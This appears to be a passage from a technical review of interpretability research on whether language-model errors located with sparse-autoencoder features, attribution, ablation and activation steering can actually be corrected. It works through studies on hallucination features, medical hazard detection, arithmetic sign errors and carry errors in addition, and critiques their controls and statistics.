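Nourbakhsh and colleagues didn't match the random features on activation frequency or edit size. They adjusted for both afterwards with a regression, which also included the number of edited tokens, the type of edit, the original margin and whether the answer was correct, the dataset, the token position and the model setting. These are the differences in average margin shift between selected and random features:

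| Edited tokens | Before adjustment | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options together | 0.041 | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.048) |
| Question | 0.023 | 0.008 (−0.001 to 0.017) |
| Options | 0.058 | 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084) |

Only the advantage at the options remains distinguishable from zero. By the audit's measure, the random features received larger edits, with a median of 14.2 compared with 11.5. If larger edits have larger effects, correcting for size alone should have widened the gap. The gap probably shrank because of another variable in the regression, or because the regression gives every feature equal weight, which the unadjusted averages don't do.

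The measure itself is also a problem, because it divides the change in a feature's activation by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and another has 5, and we raise both by two standard deviations at one token. If both decoder directions have length 1, the edit norms are 1 and 10, but the regression treats the edits as equal. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the length of the decoder direction. Including it wouldn't fix this, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the activations.

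Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used a more direct control in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They compared SAE features with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. In three models, suppressing three features together made the model produce placeholder text on unrelated tasks, but the random directions did not. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the damage, although random directions are a weak control.

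Suppressing any one of the three features at the same strength left performance on the unrelated tasks intact. The audit edited only single features, so it could have missed causes that involve several features together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that choosing features by statistical association alone isn't the best way to steer a model, and reports better results when features with similar representations are added to the selection.

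### HalluSAE

The audit also tested a rival way of choosing features. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, claim that a hallucination, here a factually wrong answer, begins with a "phase transition" inside the model. They studied Gemma-2-9B and defined an answer's "energy" at a layer as

$$E = \|a - \mu_{\text{fact}}\|^2$$

where $a$ is the list of SAE feature activations and $\mu_{\text{fact}}$ is its average over factual answers. The gap in average energy between hallucinated and factual answers was small in the first 23 layers, then grew about twentyfold over the next 13.

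The definition produces part of this gap. Write $V$ for a group's average squared distance from its own mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[E_{\text{hall}}] - \mathbb{E}[E_{\text{fact}}] = \|\mu_{\text{hall}} - \mu_{\text{fact}}\|^2 + V_{\text{hall}} - V_{\text{fact}}$$

If the two groups are equally spread out, hallucinations have the higher energy whenever the means differ. If energy were measured from the average hallucination instead of the average factual answer, the factual answers would have the higher energy by the same amount. Activations also tend to grow in later layers, and the measure doesn't correct for that. The growing gap shows that the two groups become easier to separate, but we don't need a phase transition to explain it.

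Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the 100 features in those 13 layers with the highest DLA towards the wrong answer. The classifier detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval and 0.80 on a second dataset, compared with 0.76 and 0.68 for random features from the same layers. Some features had clear patterns. For example, one was most active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993.

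The paper calls the selected features "mechanistically responsible" for hallucinations. However, it reports no edits to any feature and uses the random features only as a comparison for detection. The evidence shows that the features predict errors and point towards wrong tokens, but not that changing them would change an answer.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran that test with an adapted version that kept the method of choosing features but not the search for layers. It predicted errors only slightly better than random active features did (AUROC 0.775 versus 0.761). But editing its features at the last token moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about seven times as much as editing random features and eleven times as much as editing the audit's own selection. The repair rate was 0.332%, almost the same as the 0.347% for random features. It was higher than the 0.159% for the audit's selection,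 but the interval for the difference runs from −0.29 to +0.75 percentage points, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

The large shifts may largely reflect the size of the edits. The HalluSAE features were active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other two groups. If a feature has activation $a$ on a fraction $p$ of prompts and zero on the rest, its standard deviation is

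$$\sigma = a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation is $0.49a$ for $p = 0.58$ and $0.036a$ for $p = 0.0013$. If two features are equally strong when active, raising each by four standard deviations therefore moves the more common one almost 14 times as far. Nourbakhsh and colleagues matched the number of features tested but not how often they were active.

Even a shift of 1.76 can leave an answer unchanged if the margin is far from zero. On average, the HalluSAE edits changed the probability of the correct answer by only 0.005. In a question with two options, a shift of 1.76 has so small an effect only if the margin starts at around 5 to 7 in either direction. Many of the test answers were therefore probably too confident for these edits to flip, though an average can hide a lot of variation. The average shift was also negative, at −0.275, which is towards the wrong answer.

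Of the 711 features that the adapted classifier used, 95.5% failed the audit's filters in every setting where the classifier selected them. That is well above what we'd expect from the relative threshold alone, so these features seem unusually dependent on format or text. The filters may also explain why the features the audit selected moved the margin less than random features did at the last token. The model chooses a letter there, so features that track letters may have the most direct influence on the answer.

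### Steering the relevant concept

Confident wrong letters aren't the only errors that resist this kind of repair. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked two models to read 400 short medical cases and flag those that needed urgent action. There were 144 such hazards. Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named concepts, detected 51 of them, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65. The researchers then tried several ways to make the models detect the hazards they had missed. For Steerling, the table covers only the cases written by physicians:

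| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: set 20 hazard-related concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | Random concepts: 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related SAE features to their average on detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | Random features: 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Qwen: add the direction from missed to detected hazards at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
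| Qwen: add the equivalent direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Random direction at lower strengths only |

Steering the relevant hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than steering random concepts (p = 0.84). Steering the hazard concepts also worked best when it set them to zero. If the model missed hazards because these concepts were too weak, setting them to zero should have made its performance worse.

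Random variation in the answers could explain this. Basu and colleagues sampled the original answers at a temperature of 1, so the same prompt can produce different text each time, and they seem to have done the same for the steered answers. With random concepts set to zero, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected. The original answer hardly predicted the new one, much as if the model had just answered again. Rerunning the prompts without any edit would have shown how many "corrections" occur by chance.

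The SAE result is also hard to interpret because the experiment lacked a positive control, an edit already known to change the answer. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, yet editing the top 20 changed no classification, even at twice the chosen activation. They suggest that later layers compensated. But editing random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too small or may not have worked at all. Their SAE was also unusual in that they trained it only on the 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its features were active at each token, compared with about 30 in the SAEs that Chen and colleagues used.

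The last row shows the most promising result. At strength 5, the direction from missed to detected hazards corrected ten more cases than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it corrected. The researchers ran out of computing time for the control at strength 10. They also derived the direction from the cases they tested it on. They don't report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model wrongly flagged, so the direction may just make Qwen more likely to call any case a hazard.

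They contrast these weak repairs with a linear probe on Qwen's activations, which separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They interpret this as near-perfect knowledge that the model fails to use, but the probe had an easier task than that interpretation suggests.

Physicians wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, of which 6% were hazards. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The measured gap also depends on how the researchers read Qwen's answers. They counted detections by searching for set phrases, and refining the search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%.

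### Two repaired reasoning steps

The best example of features that both predict and cause wrong answers comes from arithmetic. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of connections. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong.

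| Task | AUROC from graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| School maths word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The arithmetic result is strong, but most of the steps the classifier flags would still be correct, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also has to flag 37% of the correct ones, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would be errors. The patterns also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored just 0.57 on the word problems.

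Zhao and colleagues then used the graphs to look for features to edit. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set the feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and then reached the correct answer, 147.

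In the other case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It reached 41, then subtracted that from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct answer, −41.

In both cases, editing a single feature corrected an error, which none of the detection results could show. The first correction supports the claim that the multiplication feature was necessary for the wrong step, at least in the version of the model with transcoders. It doesn't explain why the model tried to multiply too early. The feature is in the last layer, where features act almost directly on the next token, so setting it to zero may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely, and addition was the only other operation left. The corrected solution multiplies in its next step, so either the researchers edited only the failing step or the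 model can multiply without this feature.

The repairs are also weak evidence that the classifier's error patterns cause wrong answers. The classifier used summary statistics of whole graphs, while the edits changed single features that the researchers chose by interpreting them.

Zhao and colleagues describe the interventions as exploratory. Their only comparison was the same prompt without the edit. They do not report editing random features, matching edits by norm, or counting the repairs they attempted. A stronger test would apply the procedure to a large set of flagged steps and compare each edit with equally large edits to other active features in the same layer. It would also apply the edits to steps where multiplying is correct and count how many become wrong.

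## Why can an error be located but not corrected?

The two repaired steps suggest that we could correct a mistake by finding the component that produced it and editing that component. This assumes that knowing where a model makes a decision tells us where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

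"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) compares locating a fact in a language model with editing it. To locate a fact, the study added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then copied the original MLP outputs back into five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. To edit the fact, it changed the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer instead. How much restoring a layer's outputs helped was a poor predictor of how well editing that layer worked. The correlation between the two was close to zero in most layers and −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for such edits. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's location raised this to 94.8%.

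Average edit success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success. Location still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers carry.

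Those edits changed a model's weights, mostly to replace true answers with false ones. A 2026 preprint addresses the same question for real errors and edits to activations.

### One wrong minus sign

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. Their 3,253 cases also included correct solutions. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and directions, then froze their predictions and pass marks before scoring the other 2,253.

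A 4×4 determinant breaks into four smaller ones, each multiplied by an entry from the matrix's first row, with alternating signs. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote

$$\det(A) = -3\det(A_{11}) - (-4)\det(A_{12}) - (-4)\det(A_{13}) - (-3)\det(A_{14})$$

The third term should begin with a plus. Qwen then calculated 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323. With the right sign, the third term would have been −120 and the answer 83. A typical slip in integration by parts is to expand $x^2e^x - 2(xe^x - e^x)$ as $x^2e^x - 2xe^x - 2e^x$, when the last term should be $+2e^x$.

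To study a sign, Agarwal and colleagues fed the model its own solution up to the token just before that sign. They measured the *lead*, the logit of the sign the model originally wrote minus the logit of the other sign. When the original sign was wrong, the lead is the negative of the margin, so a lead of 5 is a margin of −5.

### When the sign becomes visible

They tracked the lead with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output directions to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. In the Qwen example, minus led by 4.82 before the first layer. The token at that position closes a bracket, and its embedding alone favours minus by about that much. Plus then led through the middle layers, and minus regained the lead for good about 95% of the way through the network.

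The lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers in 72–97% of determinant errors and 70–100% of integration-by-parts errors, depending on the model. The Qwen example counts as early by this measure because of the bracket, so a stricter test used the layer from which the lead stayed positive. By that test, only 26 of 703 determinant errors were decided early.

Correct signs usually appeared just as late. The signs in simple subtractions did too, except in Gemma-3-27B, where about half peaked near the start. So a late lead is normal when a model writes a sign, and we can infer little from it about why a sign is wrong. Also, the logit lens detects only information that already points along the output directions. It could therefore miss a much earlier error in Qwen's tracking of the alternating signs if that error was stored in another form.

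The 703 errors also exclude 377 others in which the written sign didn't lead by at least 2 logits at the end of the replay. In some of these, the replay didn't reproduce the error, and the correct sign had a higher logit than the wrong sign the model had originally written. Among Gemma's 126 held-out determinant errors, the wrong sign led in only 66.

### Layers that always push minus

DLA gave most of the credit for the written sign to MLPs in a few late layers, such as 75 and 78 of Qwen's 80 layers. To find out what these layers do, Agarwal and colleagues split the cases by the sign the model wrote. They call a layer a *stamp* if it pushes towards minus either way, and an *amplifier* if it pushes towards whichever sign the model writes. These are the average pushes towards the written sign on determinants, in logits:

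| Layer | Wrong minus | Wrong plus | Correct minus | Correct plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | +1.72 | −1.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | +2.76 | +3.38 |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +0.97 | +1.56 | +0.96 | +2.12 |
| Gemma, layer 58 | +2.18 | −0.98 | +4.56 | +2.30 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, layer 39 | +0.18 | −0.14 | +0.93 | +0.99 |

A negative number in a plus column means that the layer pushed towards minus while the model wrote plus. When the plus is wrong and minus is the right answer, this could be a stamp (a fixed push towards minus) or a failed correction. Checking the same layer on correct pluses distinguishes the two. Qwen's layer 75 pushes towards minus even when plus is right, so it is a stamp. Gemma's layer 58 looks like a stamp on errors, but it pushes towards plus when plus is right. Llama's layer 79 is a clear amplifier.

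Agarwal and colleagues found no layer among these that always pushes towards plus. The errors also lean towards minus, with 1,037 wrong minuses and 491 wrong pluses. The researchers suggest that models learn this habit from written mathematics, which marks negative results ("−67") but rarely writes "+67", though they haven't checked training text for this pattern. On 49 short arithmetic examples, layer 78 already pushed towards minus in the version of Qwen without chat training, so chat training didn't create the habit in that layer.

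### One layer, five layers and random layers

They then ablated the MLPs with the strongest evidence against them, first one at a time and then five together. For comparison, they ablated 40 random sets of five layers. The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead on held-out determinants:

| Model | Strongest single layer | Five chosen layers | Random sets of five: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
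| Llama | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 (−1.42 to +0.16) |
| Qwen | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 (−1.47 to +0.17) |
| Gemma | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 (−0.36 to +1.31) |
| Mistral | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 (−0.57 to +0.16) |
| Phi | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 (−4.47 to −1.27) |

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the chosen layers had a larger effect than any random set of layers. In Mistral they had little effect, and in Phi they had a much smaller effect than random layers.

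Agarwal and colleagues interpret the large joint effects as a sign of redundancy and self-repair. The evidence for this is strongest in Qwen, where the joint effect was 2.52, but five individual effects of at most 0.46 could add up to at most 2.30. In Llama, the effects of the two strongest layers alone add up to 3.18 of the joint 4.25, so the joint effect could simply be the sum of the individual effects.

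It is not entirely clear what the ablation replaced. According to one appendix, it removed only the part of each layer's output along the direction separating minus from plus. According to another, it replaced the layer's whole output with an average. The second account seems more likely, because a separate experiment that removed this direction at Llama's layer 79 lowered the lead by only 0.86, about half the effect in the table.

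Ablating single attention heads did little, even when their attribution scores were high. One head in Phi had a DLA of 2.89 on determinants, more than any MLP in that model. Removing it lowered the lead by 0.46 in one run and had no effect in a repeat. In Gemma, however, ablating either of two heads with DLA near zero shifted the lead by more than 1 logit on the integration task, presumably because these heads influence later MLPs.

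### Subtracting the minus direction

The steering experiment used the difference between the output directions for minus and plus, adjusted for the final rescaling and scaled to length 1. If $w$ is what an MLP writes and $\hat{d}$ is this sign direction, the edit is

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w^\top \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

At strength $\alpha = 1$, the MLP no longer writes anything along the sign direction. Higher strengths reverse its contribution, so if it originally wrote 2 units towards minus, it writes 2 towards plus at $\alpha = 2$ and 4 towards plus at $\alpha = 3$. A flip at the highest strength therefore shows that the layer can control the sign, but not that its original output was necessary for the error.

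Agarwal and colleagues applied the edit to two late layers per model at all three strengths. Stronger edits flipped more wrong minuses, except in Phi, where the number barely rose. At $\alpha = 3$, the edit flipped 294 of the 923 wrong minuses in the discovery and held-out cases combined, while random directions of equal size flipped 1.

The random control rules out general disruption, but it is especially easy to beat here because the sign direction is close to the most efficient direction for changing this logit difference. Making the same edit in single middle layers also had almost no effect, but those layers probably write little along the sign direction, so the edits there would be much smaller.

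The held-out results varied widely:

| Model | Determinants: late errors | Determinants: wrong minuses flipped | Integration: late errors | Integration: wrong minuses flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Llama | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
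| Phi | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) |

The "late errors" columns include discovery cases and show the share of errors whose lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. That share doesn't predict how many errors flip. The top result, 93%, comes from only 14 cases. Some flips went the wrong way because the replayed model already preferred plus and the edit pushed it to minus, but 273 of the 294 flips across all 923 cases were repairs.

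The type of layer doesn't predict the flip rate well either. Agarwal and colleagues argue that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. But Llama, which has the clearest amplifier, flipped more often on both tasks than Qwen, which has the clearest stamp.

Of the 29 predictions that could be scored, 23 met their pass marks. That is a good record, but the steering results were less strictly preregistered than it suggests. Llama's determinant steering was added to the plan later as an exploratory test. For Gemma, layers 55 and 58 had been fixed in advance, but the main results use layers 58 and 60, which did better on the held-out data.

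### Why Phi-4 resists

On the discovery determinants, Phi's wrong signs led the correct ones by a median of 17.8 logits, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as probable. The median leads for Gemma, Llama and Qwen were roughly 5.5 to 7.5 logits, and Mistral's was lower. On integration by parts, most of Phi's leads were between 28 and 32 logits.

In held-out determinants where the wrong sign led at the start, the edit lowered that sign's lead by an average of 8.0 logits in Phi, compared with 7.2 in Llama, 5.5 in Mistral and 3.3 in Gemma. Measured by the lead instead of by flips, Phi responded more strongly than those three models, but its answers started much further from the point where the other sign would win.

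On determinants, the edit at $\alpha = 3$ typically left about 58% of the wrong answer's original lead. A lead of 17.8 would fall to about 10.3, and the model would still be confidently wrong. The only two discovery errors that flipped had started with leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

Large leads may not be the whole explanation. Qwen's ten discovery errors on integration by parts had a median lead of 17.3, almost the same as Phi's on determinants, yet the edit flipped 3 of Qwen's 10 errors and only 1 of Phi's 51. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the way a model writes the sign probably matters too.

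In Phi, about 15 MLP layers contribute to the sign the model writes. The two layers that Agarwal and colleagues edited account for only 19% of the MLPs' total contribution towards that sign on determinants and 26% on integration by parts. On determinants, ablating the 15 highest-scoring layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34. On integration by parts, it increased the lead by 2.23, which Agarwal and colleagues can't yet explain.

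Much stronger edits could flip Phi's answers. At $\alpha = 12$, editing layer 39 alone flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. But the edit lowered the lead by 31.3 on average, more than the largest lead in the group, so it overrode what the model had computed. When Agarwal and colleagues instead calculated a separate strength for each error from its response to smaller edits, they flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

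The paper calls Phi the best-localised model because its errors peak latest, which is a loose sense of "localised". The readout showed when the wrong sign became visible, but the ablations didn't identify a small group of layers responsible for it, and ablating random layers had a larger effect than ablating the chosen ones. The error was hard to correct partly because researchers hadn't found its mechanism, so Phi is weaker evidence than the title suggests for the claim that researchers can find an error's mechanism and still be unable to correct it.

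### What the edit does to correct answers

If the edit removed the cause of the errors, it should leave correct answers mostly alone. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same direction at the same strength to correct solutions. These are the determinant results at $\alpha = 3$, again with discovery and held-out cases together:

| Model | Wrong minuses flipped | Wrong pluses flipped | Correct minuses broken | Correct pluses broken |
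|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

In Llama, the edit broke 95% of the correct minus signs and none of the correct plus signs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it removes minus signs whether or not they are wrong. In all four models that responded, the share of correct minus signs it broke was larger than the share of wrong ones it flipped.

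In Llama, the edit repaired 62 determinant errors, counting both signs, and broke 131 correct answers. The balance would probably be worse in ordinary use, because Llama solved 81% of the determinants in the original problem set. Someone who tested the edit only on errors would have seen a promising repair rate and missed the answers it broke.

The edit didn't only remove minus signs, since it also changed 29 of Llama's wrong pluses to minus. We would expect this from an amplifier, because reversing its output weakens whichever sign the model has chosen. The correct pluses may have survived because they started with larger leads over minus. In Mistral, the edit made both correct pluses and correct minuses wrong.

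The sign direction comes only from the output directions for "−" and "+", so it contains no information about the problem. The layers wrote along it for correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the edit was not selective. Repairing errors selectively would require something that distinguishes a wrong minus from a correct one, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether such a direction exists.

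Qwen's integration problems are a partial exception. The edit flipped 13 of 35 wrong minuses and broke none of 50 correct ones. The correct minuses may simply have had larger leads, in which case the edit separated less confident answers from more confident ones. Qwen wrote no pluses at these positions, so the test on correct pluses can't be run for this task.

These counts cover only the next sign in a replayed solution. A repaired sign would still have to lead to a correct final answer. Agarwal and colleagues let the models continue writing after the edit, and results from a small sample agreed with the replay results. At high edit strengths, though, the solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so they couldn't score complete solutions on a large scale.

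### Donors that wrote the same sign

Patching also seemed to repair some of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the output of one of Llama's MLPs at the token before the sign with its average over correct solutions. At layer 79, this lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.81 on average and flipped the sign in 27 of 189 determinant errors. The correct runs seem to have supplied something that the failing runs lacked.

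The donor runs also differed from the failing runs in which sign they produced. Suppose a layer always adds 2 units towards the sign the model is about to produce, whether or not that sign is correct. If half the correct donors produced plus and half produced minus, the layer's average output across them is zero. Patching that average into a run that wrongly produces minus lowers the lead of minus by 2, even though the layer carries no information about correctness. If every donor produced minus, the average is 2 units towards minus and the patch changes nothing.

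When Agarwal and colleagues used only donors that had written the same sign as the failing run, the effect at layer 79 reversed. The patch raised the wrong sign's lead by 1.00, and only 8 of the 189 errors flipped. At layer 77, the lead rose by 2.27 and none flipped. The attribution scores suggest that the effect at layer 79 reversed because this layer pushes harder towards the written sign in correct solutions than in wrong ones, especially for minus (2.76 against 1.13). An average from correct runs with the same sign therefore strengthens the mistake.

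They also patched in the other direction and conclude that an error can be written into a correct answer, even though a correct state can't be copied into a failing run. The patches themselves give this conclusion little support. Copying the average output from failing runs into correct ones lowered Llama's lead by up to 3.09 on determinants but broke none of 130 answers, and in Qwen it broke at most one. Many of Mistral's correct answers did break, but under the subtraction edit, not a patch. The donors for these reverse patches also mixed both signs, so even the shifts in Llama's lead may partly reflect which signs the patches copied in.

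### Successful edits in random places

Even if an edit corrects errors, it may be weak evidence of where they arise. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B, an older chat model, answer truthfully on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Following earlier work, they chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering these heads along the average difference between their activations on true and false answers worked much better than steering random heads in the same way.

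That comparison can't show whether the chosen heads are special, because the choice of heads and the steering directions came from the same activations, so heads with poor probes also got noisy directions. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to a model whose attention layers they had fine-tuned without limiting the changes to a set of heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were as effective on their own, and none of these had high probe accuracy.

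The same problem limits what the successful flips in the sign study show. Agarwal and colleagues compared their edit with random directions and with the same subtraction in middle layers, but not with the best possible edit to those layers. The flips show that the late layers can control the sign, but an optimised edit elsewhere might control it just as well.

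## How can residual-stream geometry show why an error arises?

Whether an edit corrects a wrong sign depends partly on how close the model was to giving a different answer, which we can describe geometrically. We can treat the final state of the residual stream as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The output directions divide this space into regions, one for each token, and the model writes the token whose region contains the point. When the model errs, the point is in the wrong region, and to explain the error we have to find out what put it there.

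### The shortest edit

"Canberra" and "Sydney" tie wherever $u^\top r = 0$. These points form a flat boundary, and the quickest way to reach it is to move straight along $u$, the answer-difference direction. The shortest edit that produces a tie, and its length, are

$$\Delta^* = -\frac{m}{\|u\|^2}\,u, \qquad \|\Delta^*\| = \frac{|m|}{\|u\|}$$

In the toy error, the margin $m$ is −2 and $u$ has length 1, so the shortest edit that reaches the boundary has length 2. Edits in other directions must be longer: along a unit vector $v$, the distance to the boundary is $|m|/|v^\top u|$, which is 4 for feature A's direction and 20 for B's. Setting A's activation of 4 to zero moves the state exactly to the boundary, while setting B's activation of 10 to zero covers only half the distance. A typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions would need an edit of length 128.

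A third answer can make the edit needed to repair an error longer than the formula suggests. Suppose the logits are 2 for "Sydney", 1.5 for "Melbourne" and 0 for "Canberra", and the three output directions are at right angles and equally long. The shortest edit that ties "Canberra" with "Sydney" raises "Canberra" by 1 and lowers "Sydney" by 1. Both are then at 1, but "Melbourne" is still at 1.5, so the top answer is still wrong.

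The final rescaling changes an error's distance from the boundary but usually not the boundary itself. In models such as Llama and Qwen, it divides all the logits by the same positive number $s$, so it can't change which logit is larger. It also multiplies each entry of the stream by a learned constant, which we can absorb into $u$. The distance in the stream before rescaling is $s\,|m|/\|u\|$. If $\|u\| = 1$, an error with a margin of −2 is 2 units from the boundary when $s = 1$ and 10 units from it when $s = 5$.

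At earlier layers, the boundary is the set of states from which the rest of the model would compute a tie, and it can curve. Dividing the margin by the length of the margin's gradient estimates the distance to the boundary, but only for short edits. In the saturation example, where either of two features could produce "Sydney" on its own, the gradient was zero, so the estimated distance would be infinite even though removing both features corrects the answer.

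A large distance from the boundary helps explain why Phi-4's wrong signs were so hard to flip, because removing one contributor can still leave the state far away.

To explain an error, we have to connect the state's position to something the model was computing. Boundary distance alone doesn't do this, because every wrong answer has a shortest edit that would correct it, whatever caused the error, and the direction of that edit depends on the right and wrong answers rather than on the question.

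### How a model arranges a sum

Addition is a good place to look for this connection because we know every intermediate result. In *The Shape of Addition*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the total one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written any of the columns that produce it.

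The *raw sum* of a column is the total of its three digits. The raw sum plus the carry from the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2, ends in the correct digit. For example, a raw sum of 1 gives the digit 1 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1 and 3 with a carry of 2.

Wen and colleagues recorded the final-layer state just before the model wrote the fifth digit and mapped these states in two dimensions. The states formed ten clusters, one for each value of the digit the model was about to write. Within each cluster, they separated into strands according to the correct carry. States with the same raw sum formed a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, the path for a raw sum of 1 ran through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

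The strands are more informative than the ten clusters. The model can write a digit only if its final state is on that digit's side of the boundary, so the clusters are expected. But it could write the correct digit without representing which carry produced it.

UMAP, the mapping method, keeps neighbouring points together but can distort longer distances, so a path on the map may not exist in the residual stream. Wen and colleagues found similar strands with a second mapping method. Distances in the original 2,560 dimensions also followed the expected order, except for raw sums ending in 8 or 9. The paths for those sums would have to jump from the cluster for 9 to the cluster for 0.

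Most wrong digits were off by one. Their states tended to lie in the sparse regions between the correct cluster and its neighbour on the same path. Wen and colleagues call these errors *geometric slippages*. The state shifts towards the next digit up if the model carries too much, and towards the next digit down if it carries too little.

To predict when this happens, they define the *carry potential* $\Phi$, which is the total of all the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column:

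$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}, \qquad \text{carry} = \lfloor \Phi \rfloor$$

Here $r_j$ is the raw sum $j$ columns to the right, and $\lfloor \Phi \rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. A potential of 0.95 means no carry, and a potential of 1.02 means a carry of 1. They propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some error and then rounds its estimate down. If the estimation error has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the chance of a wrong carry is

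$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers carries that are too small, and the second covers carries that are too large.

### One wrong carry

A real error from the paper shows how this works:

$$651{,}507{,}672{,}825 + 369{,}229{,}089{,}834 + 294{,}552{,}136{,}401$$

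The correct total is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. Its first six digits are right, and the first mistake is the 9 in the millions column, which should be 8. (The study analyses only the first wrong digit, because the model computes everything after it from an incorrect partial answer.)

The millions digits are 7, 9 and 2, so the raw sum is 18. The columns to the right have raw sums of 7, 18, 17, 20, 5 and 10, which gives

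$$\Phi = 0.7 + 0.18 + 0.017 + 0.002 + 0.00005 + 0.00001 = 0.89906$$

The carry is therefore 0, and the correct digit is 8. The model wrote 9, as it would with a carry of 1. On the proposed account, the state should have been in the cluster for 8, close to the boundary with the cluster for 9, and an overestimate of about 0.1 moved it across.

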